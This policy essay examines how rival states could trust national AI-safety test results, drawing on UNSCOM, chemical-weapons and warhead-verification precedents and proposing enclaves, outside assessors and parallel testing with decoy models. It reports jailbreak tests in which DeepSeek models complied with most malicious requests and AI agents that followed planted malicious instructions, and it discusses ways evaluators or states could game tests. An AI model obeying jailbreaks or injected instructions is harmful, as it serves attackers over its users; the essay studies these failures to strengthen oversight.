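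After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for banned weapons, relying heavily on experts lent by governments. Iraq accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States, barred its American staff and stopped cooperating altogether in October 1998, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors shortly before American and British air strikes that December, and they never went back.

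Iraq's accusation that UNSCOM was being used for spying was partly true, although Iraq was hiding things from the commission and had an obvious motive to make it. Gellman (1999) reported that American intelligence services had placed agents and eavesdropping equipment in the UN teams for three years to listen to the Iraqi military, without UNSCOM's knowledge. A White House spokesman, David Leavy, acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but said this was to support UNSCOM. In CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, he declined to comment on whether the commission had known.

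The main newspaper reports appeared in early 1999, after the inspections had ended, so they did not cause the breakdown, but they made it harder to send UNSCOM back. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, wrote at the time that the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. UNSCOM could lose credibility even if all its findings on Iraqi weapons were accurate, because Iraq objected to what the borrowed staff did with their access.

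A UN panel soon recommended that the inspectors be UN employees wherever possible, not experts on loan, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, though the Washington Institute notes that France, Russia and China abstained. UNMOVIC employed its inspectors on UN contracts and at first could not share classified information with intelligence agencies. The Council on Foreign Relations calls UNMOVIC weaker than UNSCOM, so the new rules may have made inspections somewhat more credible but less effective.

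UN contracts made it harder for Iraq to call the inspectors American spies, but they did not persuade the United States to accept what the inspectors found. Iraq let UNMOVIC's inspectors in only in November 2002, under threat of invasion. By March 2003 they had found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The United States invaded anyway, and American search teams later found no stockpiles either.

The comparison with AI testing is loose, because UNSCOM inspected a foreign country, whereas a national institute would test its own country's models. An NSA expert on loan to the US centre would therefore have no foreign communications to intercept. The parallel would be much closer if states let one another's experts observe tests. A GCHQ observer might then have access to a Chinese company's premises, and Beijing could cite UNSCOM as a reason to refuse the visit.

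### American tests of Chinese models

The US centre has published assessments of Chinese models, though it has not certified American ones to China. In September 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task.

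These findings are specific, and outsiders could try to repeat some of them, since DeepSeek lets anyone download its models. But Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the minister responsible for the centre, announced them as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they made it clear that "American AI dominates". A Chinese official could have doubted the report because of that announcement alone, without knowing about the centre's ties with the NSA.

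The assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 was much more careful. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, the centre chose its tests in advance so that it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. It reported that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. The centre put V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, whereas DeepSeek's figures implied a gap of about two months.

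Most of the disagreement comes from three of the nine tests, on which V4 Pro scored 33 to 39 percentage points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On the other six, all in software, science or mathematics, the two models scored within seven points of each other. Two of the three tests with large gaps use unpublished questions. The third is a hacking test that the centre built from existing challenges, and the centre estimated V4 Pro's score on it from a subset of the tasks.

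Unpublished questions stop developers from training on the test, but they also leave DeepSeek unable to check the results that count most against it.

Beijing has responded sharply to other American and British claims. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the American cyber defence agency accused DeepSeek and three other Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models on an industrial scale. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, reports that a foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, told the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears". Feng (2026), in *China rejects US cyber smear*, reports that in August another spokesperson answered American hacking charges by accusing the NSA of attacking the centre that keeps China's official time.

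Mao's response to Britain in November bears more directly on AI institutes. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre, which works with UK AISI, had predicted that China would very probably often use AI for hacking by 2028. Mao replied that such claims would damage Britain's credibility "in global cooperation on AI safety governance", as Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026) reports. She used an intelligence service's claim to question Britain's standing on AI safety as a whole.

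All of these were replies to accusations, not to model assessments, and Mao might well have rejected the same accusations from a university. They indicate what Chinese officials could say publicly about an institute with ties to the NSA or GCHQ, but they are poor evidence of how much those ties would change what the officials privately believed.

### A Chinese certifier

American officials would have the same difficulty believing a Chinese result. Suppose a Chinese institute borrowed chemists from the Academy of Military Medical Sciences and then certified that no Chinese model gives useful help with nerve agents. The academy's laboratory is one of two Chinese laboratories on the OPCW's list and has passed the OPCW's recent proficiency tests. But in December 2021 the US Commerce Department, the US centre's parent department, put the academy on a trade blacklist over biotechnology work for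 the Chinese military. That would make it hard for US officials to rely on the academy's judgement, and Chinese officials could reasonably ask why they should trust Livermore.

Washington might not trust a purely civilian Chinese institute much more. Suppose American officials saw a 60% chance of steering without the military chemists and a 65% chance with them. With the earlier values of f, borrowing the chemists would cut a violator's chance of a clean certificate from 80% to about 69%. A clean certificate would then raise the officials' belief that China was complying from 70% to about 76%, or to 73% without the chemists. The chemists would make the certificate better evidence, but it would be weak evidence either way. For states this suspicious of each other, the choice of experts matters less than whether the rival can check anything for itself.

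### The encryption warning of December 2026

The NSA's public warning of 2 December 2026, which followed discoveries by AI companies about encryption now in use, is an example of official assurance without evidence. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed to journalists that the discovery was new and "valid". Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the British agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

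On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies withheld their methods and had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when.

Whitehouse's confirmation is useful to a British bank that trusts GCHQ's mathematicians, who could presumably spot a bad argument. It is much less useful to a government that distrusts the NSA, because Whitehouse's agency heard about the discovery from the Americans and has not publicly explained how it checked their claim. An ally's endorsement adds little independent evidence if the ally has seen only what the first agency chose to share. The same would be true if UK AISI endorsed an American weapons certificate after a secret briefing.

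Even so, the encryption warning is easier to believe than a clean weapons certificate would be. The NSA was reporting weaknesses in systems that Americans use, and other mathematicians may eventually find and publish the same weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI also plan to move their own systems to newer encryption in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of schedule, and companies rarely take on that much work for a problem they have invented. A government that certifies its own compliance benefits from the result, and outsiders may never see the test.

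A determined sceptic could still find a motive in the encryption case, because the NSA was steering people towards particular standards, as it had with Dual_EC and later with Simon and Speck. But this time NIST had chosen the main replacements through an open competition.

### Whether a rival would value competence more

A rival might care more about competence than about ties. A Chinese weapons chemist given a certificate by an institute with no weapons chemists would know that its staff could have missed almost anything. The same chemist might have considerable respect for Porton Down or Livermore. In the model, the rival has to estimate f because it cannot see the true figure. If it thought the civilian institute would miss 80% of violations instead of 50%, borrowing experts would improve the certificate unless suspicion of steering rose above about 79%.

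The OPCW's list gives this argument some support, because 24 states have put forward laboratories for a network in which military chemists do much of the work. The organisation also publishes the laboratories' proficiency test results, so nobody has to take a country's word that its chemists are competent. In their last three tests for environmental samples, Russia's military laboratory got three As and the UK's Porton Down got two As and a B.

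Nuclear testing is a stronger example. In the 1980s American officials suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding a treaty limit of 150 kilotons on underground explosions. In 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The visiting scientists included people from the nuclear weapons programmes, who understood what they were measuring. The measurements helped the two governments agree on verification rules, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

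But each side relied on its own instruments, not on a certificate from the other. The OPCW likewise accepts a military laboratory's analysis only alongside that of at least one other laboratory. Neither example shows a state believing a rival's weapons agency when that agency vouched for its own country. They suggest that weapons experts can convince one another when both sides take part, which is a good reason to involve them. They give little reason to expect that a signature from Porton Down would reassure Russia.

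An experiment could partly measure whether a rival state would believe the result. Researchers would give arms control specialists in several countries the same imaginary certificate, but tell some that a civilian institute had written it alone, others that the institute had borrowed defence scientists, and the rest that a defence laboratory had done all the work. Each version would need a little over 90 readers to give an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in the share who believed it. Researchers could find that many academics but not that many serving Chinese or Russian officials, who might also give the answer that suited their government.

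The OPCW may already have more reliable evidence on whether borrowed experts reduce states' trust in an inspectorate. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a state can refuse any proposed inspector by objecting in writing within 30 days of acknowledging receipt of the list. If states have refused people from defence laboratories much more often than people from universities, borrowed experts probably do reduce trust. If the rates are similar, the effect may be small. The OPCW could publish the totals without naming any inspector or state.

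Actual negotiations would be even better evidence. British negotiators could offer China a choice between two teams to test British models, one made up of university scientists and another that also included chemists from Porton Down. If the Chinese government cared mainly about competence, it would ask for the team with the chemists, and would probably want to send some of its own chemists too.

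## Ways to use the experts without giving them control

A government can use weapons scientists' knowledge in its AI tests without giving their employers control of the results. It can set rules for the experts it borrows, use encryption to keep each side's secrets from the other, or let other countries repeat the test. Most of these methods protect only part of an institute's independence, and only a few would do much to persuade a rival state.

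### Rules for borrowed experts

If Dstl lent a chemist to UK AISI, the chemist could take instructions only from the institute, which would also write their performance review. Dstl would agree not to recall them during a test or ask them about unpublished results. These terms would make it easier for the chemist to reach a finding that Dstl disliked, but they would not help the institute choose its own topics or publish. Dstl would also lose a scarce specialist for a year or two. The arrangement would probably not reassure a rival, because the chemist would still have a job at Porton Down to return to.

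The institute also needs a written right to reject the chemist's advice. NIST's outside advisers recommended the same right in 2014 for advice from the NSA. The right is useless if staff always defer to the chemist, so staff could mark the model's answers first, and the chemist could mark them without seeing the staff's marks. Whenever the chemist's mark replaced theirs, someone would write down why.

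Even then, a borrowed expert might quietly mark dangerous answers as harmless. The institute can check for this by adding answers it already knows to be dangerous to the set the expert grades. An expert who downgraded one dangerous answer in five would have about a 1% chance of marking all 20 planted answers correctly. The check fails if the expert downgrades only answers that involve a secret the institute doesn't know, because the institute can't plant those.

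Neither rule would have helped the US centre when officials told it to stop publishing its reports. The centre would have needed a law requiring it to publish a summary after every test, or a notice that it had withheld one. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian guidance document, recommends giving readers enough information to understand and trust a result. A short summary could often do this without revealing the test questions.

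If an institute withheld only its alarming results, attackers could use the notices of withheld reports to identify which models to try. Suppose instead that it tests 50 models, finds five dangerous, and withholds those five reports along with ten harmless ones chosen at random. A model with a withheld report would then have only a one in three chance of being dangerous, but the public would lose ten useful reports.

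The notice should also name whoever asked for the secrecy, even if that was a politician. Rules that applied only to the security agencies would not have covered the White House's instruction to the US centre.

### Cleared assessors from outside

In an October 2026 proposal for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu warns that if the NSA both sets and applies the standard for hacking ability under Executive Order 14409, a mistake could needlessly delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one reach the public without safeguards. Developers may also decline to join a voluntary scheme if they cannot tell whether the NSA treats every company alike.

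Liu wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to do the testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) sets out the plan in five steps:

1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmark, as they do now.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the defence department assigns it to a research centre.
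3. The centre tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps full records.
4. The centre sends its sponsor a classified report, which states for each standard whether the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or is undetermined.
5. The NSA's director reads the report and makes the final decision.

Liu estimates the cost at $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that. Even $30 million is about three times the US centre's funding for 2026.

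The plan would solve only half of the problem it addresses. The research centres would apply the benchmark, but nobody outside the government would review it, and the NSA could still overrule the centres. Liu models the plan on FedRAMP, the programme in which independent assessors check cloud services before federal agencies use them. But FedRAMP's security requirements are public, so anyone can criticise them.

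The written report would still be valuable. If a research centre found that a model exceeded the threshold and the NSA's director decided otherwise, the congressional intelligence committees could ask why. At present they might never learn that anyone had disagreed.

The research centres are independent of AI companies but much less independent of the security agencies. Each of the four centres Liu suggests has a sponsor among the agencies that the order puts in charge of the programme, and must fully disclose its activities to that sponsor. One of them, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, does its research for the NSA. The centres are therefore a weak protection against a result the NSA wants, and a Chinese official would have little reason to distinguish them from the NSA.

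A research centre with a civilian sponsor would be better. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes creating one under the Commerce Department to measure and evaluate AI models. The centre would need staff with security clearances, and the NSA would have to let them see the benchmark. The government could also give the same model to a defence-sponsored centre and a civilian-sponsored one, then compare their reports.

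### What two bills would fix in law

H.R. 9363, a US House bill, would write most of the middle view into law. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would establish a centre inside NIST that could run classified and unclassified tests, including tests for cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Its director would have to consult the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies, but would not need their agreement. The director could also take findings directly to the National Security Council.

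The bill protects publication less well. The director "may" publish an assessment but would not have to, and would need a developer's consent to publish anything the developer supplied. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no special protection from dismissal. The centre would get $20 million a year, about double its present funding, but the law would expire after five years.

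The bill would also make it difficult for the centre to vouch for a ban. It would permit the centre to exchange information and staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in a "foreign adversary", a legal category that includes China and Russia.

Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, would give the NSA more access to models but less say over what counts as a serious risk. His draft bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would require developers to give the NSA a working copy of any frontier model at least 21 days before release. A company that refused would face fines of at least $100,000 a day. But a new board inside NIST would work out how to judge which abilities make a model a serious risk. The NSA, NIST, the civilian cyber defence agency, and the commerce and treasury secretaries would each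 choose at least one board member. The commerce secretary would add outside experts, including some from AI companies.

The board would decide by majority vote, so the NSA could not decide alone. Members would have to publicly disclose their employment and financial interests, and could not vote on anything that would directly and materially benefit them or their employers. A strict reading of this rule might keep the NSA's member out of some votes on hacking. But every member would need a Top Secret clearance and would lose their seat if the government refused one, so security officials could still keep a critic off the board.

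Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless they become law first.

### Running secret questions on a secret model

A secure enclave could let an institute test a company's model when the company does not want to hand over the model and the institute does not want to reveal its questions. The enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts data in memory, so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the process, which works roughly as follows.

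1. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to sign messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. The company or the institute rents the computer and starts the enclave. The chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory.
3. The chip calculates a fingerprint of each layer of software in the enclave and signs the results. Changing a single character of the software would change its fingerprint.
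4. Each side compares these fingerprints with those of software it has inspected. If they match, the company sends in its model and the institute sends in its questions, both over encrypted connections.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. It may black out secret passages, provided the enclave confirms that those passages use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
6. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result and shuts down.

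The agreed result could be a single score, or just a yes or no. The two sides would also have to limit the number of tests. If a company could rerun the test after every small change to its model, it would gradually learn from the scores alone what the questions were about.

The users have to trust that the manufacturer has kept its keys safe, that it will not conspire with the cloud company that owns the computer, and that the software has no security flaws. Some of the chip's own software is secret, so they have to trust the manufacturer about that too. Physical attacks are another danger. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract signing keys from such chips with equipment costing less than $1,000.

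A British institute testing an American company's model might accept these conditions, but a Chinese institute might not, because Intel, Nvidia and the largest cloud companies are American. The US government could pressure all of them at once.

### The pilots so far

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for this kind of test, ran a small trial with UK AISI and Anthropic, which it describes in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. Neither side risked a real secret, because Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, and the test used five rows from a public set of biology questions.

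The first test with real secrets on both sides came in August 2026. Google DeepMind provided Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and AVERI, a non-profit that evaluates AI, tested it with prompts that no model had seen, on subjects including chemical, biological and nuclear hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test on harmful content. In their announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) expect the method to become particularly important for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

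The published accounts focus on the method and give no scores for the model. They also show how much AVERI had to trust Google, which made the model, owned the cloud computers and ran the service that verified the enclave's signatures. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that some of Google's code was too difficult to replace with public code, so AVERI went ahead knowing it could not inspect all of it. Legal agreements and code reviews caused more delay than the encryption, which slowed the computers by less than 5%.

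AVERI's staff read and marked the answers themselves. In a weapons test, a borrowed chemist might do this, and the enclave would not stop the chemist from marking dishonestly. An automatic marker inside the enclave would mark the answers without showing them to anyone, but a weapons expert would have to write its marking scheme. Enclaves therefore help keep secrets, but the institute would still depend on borrowed experts' judgement.

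The US centre signed its own research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), the agreement covers tests in which the data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. Weapons tests would fit that description, but the only uses NIST mentions are measuring AI's effects on work and productivity. By early December, NIST had listed no results from the agreement among the centre's updates.

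### Lessons from dismantling nuclear warheads

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a similar problem for much longer. To verify that a country has dismantled a warhead, they need to know that a sealed container holds one, but they can't look inside without learning how to build a warhead. A device called an information barrier measures the container and shows the inspectors only whether it passed.

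Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) jointly designed a device that measured the gamma radiation coming from a container and used software to check whether it matched the material the host had declared. The device showed a green light for a match and a red light otherwise, then deleted its data. Since the inspectors saw only a light, their confidence depended on having helped to design the device. They could also ask the host to swap parts of it, then examine the parts the host removed.

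In June 2009 the two countries tried the device in an exercise. Norway played a nuclear state called Torland, and Britain played the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for plutonium. The light turned green all four times the inspectors used the device, and they were highly confident that the same object had gone through every stage of the dismantling. But they could not confirm that it had been a nuclear weapon to begin with. The two governments called this the "initialisation problem" and did not solve it.

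A second exercise, in 2010, showed that secrecy can badly damage an inspection. Norway and the United Kingdom swapped roles and used a building at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, where the British hosts had orders to put security first. According to the two countries' paper *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the Norwegians received no plans of the building and could not learn how the hosts had built the containers. They left unsure how the building fitted into the dismantling process and worried that the hosts could fake the radiation reading. Participants' confidence was also easy to disrupt in a separate American and British exercise, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

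These were close allies with only the usual secrets to hide. A Chinese inspector would presumably find the same gaps far more suspicious.

An enclave that releases only a pass or a fail is an information barrier for AI models, so the British and Norwegian experience suggests that rival states should design the test program together. They could also guard against tampered hardware by choosing it at random. For example, the host could supply ten identical computers, and the inspectors could pick one for the test and take the other nine home to examine. If the host had tampered with only one, there would be a one in ten chance of the inspectors using it for the test, and they would probably discover tampering with all ten.

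### Several institutes, one model

A government that distrusts every other country's test can run its own. In parallel testing, a company freezes a model and several institutes test it, each with its own hidden questions. Each institute submits its scores before seeing the others'. No single agency can then choose all the questions, change all the findings or block all the reports.

To make dishonest marking harder, the organisers could include decoys. Suppose the US centre, a Chinese institute and Singapore's institute test an American model for help with chemical weapons. An enclave holds three models, labelled A, B and C in random order. One is the American model. The others are decoys that anyone can already download, one bad at chemistry and one that all three governments know to be good at it. Each institute puts 50 questions of its own to each model, with these invented results:

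| Institute | Dangerous answers from A | Dangerous answers from B | Dangerous answers from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Chinese institute | 2 | 31 | 17 |
| Singapore's institute | 1 | 27 | 14 |

The enclave then reveals that A was the weak decoy, B the strong one and C the American model. The US centre found almost nothing wrong with B, although B gave dangerous answers to more than half of the other two institutes' questions. Either the US centre's questions were poor or it marked almost everything as harmless, so its low count for C is little evidence that C is safe. The decoys also discourage false accusations, because a Chinese institute that marked everything as dangerous would have done the same to the weak decoy.

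The US centre could cheat more cleverly by marking the strong decoy honestly and clearing only the American model. But it would see dangerous answers from two models and have to guess which was American. Four more strong decoys would cut its chance of guessing correctly to one in six.

This works only if the institutes can't recognise the models, and testers who have used an American model for months might well know its style. The enclave could rewrite every answer in the same plain style, though the rewriting might introduce mistakes.

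Parallel testing would reduce a rival's suspicion of steering more than any of the other arrangements. China would have no reason to think that the US government had steered the marks given by China's own institute, and would mainly have to worry about honest mistakes and the integrity of the enclave. Parallel testing is hard to arrange, because each country needs its own experts and the company has to accept foreign testers.

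### What allies have tried

No rival states seem to have tested an AI model this way. The closest example is the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026. According to the CAISI report, Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target in 41 public tasks based on flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, while the best models did so in 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3 did complete a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts.

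The two institutes published one joint set of results for Kimi K3, so readers can't see whether they ever disagreed. Their governments are also close allies, and both regard China, where the model was made, as a competitor. A Chinese official would learn much more if the institutes published separate results for an American model. But this assessment is unusually easy to check, because Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3, can run the 41 public tasks itself.

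Britain and the United States also belong to a ten-member international network. The AI Security Institute lists the other members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. China is not a member. The network has run joint tests to improve its methods, and it found in earlier exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". Institutes that got different results would therefore need to rule out ordinary differences in method before accusing anyone of steering the results.

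### Dangerous questions and swapped models

Parallel testing could spread the knowledge it is meant to contain. An enclave can keep each institute's questions secret from the others, but the people who mark a model's answers have to read them. China's military chemists would probably learn little about nerve agents from an American model, though an institute in a country with no such experts might learn a good deal. Hacking ability is easier to test safely, because a program inside the enclave can check whether an attack worked without showing the attack to anyone.

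Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for parallel testing. An American tester who gave Restricted Data to a foreign institute could go to prison, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear states from helping others get nuclear weapons. Parallel testing would therefore have to begin with hacking and perhaps some biology, and leave out weapon design.

American policy may be an obstacle too. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asks whether the government's unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, even UK AISI might lose early access to American models.

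A state could also submit one model for testing and use another, which is the initialisation problem again. The institutes can use a fingerprint of the model's file to confirm that they all tested the same file, but not that anyone uses that file. For a model on public sale, they could buy ordinary access, ask both the public version and the frozen one the same random questions, and compare the answers. Safeguards and updates would cause some differences, so the company would have to explain them.

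This is impossible for a secret military model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building devices into AI computers that could prove a test ran on the right model without revealing the model or the questions. The devices could also help verify how the company had trained the model. But they would have to be inside the computers the military uses, and a government that wanted to cheat could run its secret model on computers without them.

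### Which costs each arrangement addresses

The table rates how far each arrangement would reduce the main costs of relying on security agencies.

| Arrangement | Biased findings | Agencies choosing the topics | Secrecy about results | A rival's distrust | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed experts who answer to the institute | Some help | None | None | Very little | Loans are common, but their terms are rarely public |
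| Right to reject advice, with planted answers | Strong if staff know the subject | None | None | Little | Advisers recommended the right to NIST in 2014 |
| Duty to publish a summary or admit withholding it | Some help | Little | Strong | Some | No known case in AI weapons testing |
| Cleared outside assessors | Catches honest mistakes | None | Helps only cleared readers | Little | Proposed for the NSA's benchmark |
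| Secure enclave | Little | None | Allows a score without the questions | Some, if the rival trusts the chips | Small pilots in 2024 and 2026 |
| Parallel tests with decoys | Strong | Strong | Strong, if each institute may publish | The most | Allies have tested together, without decoys |
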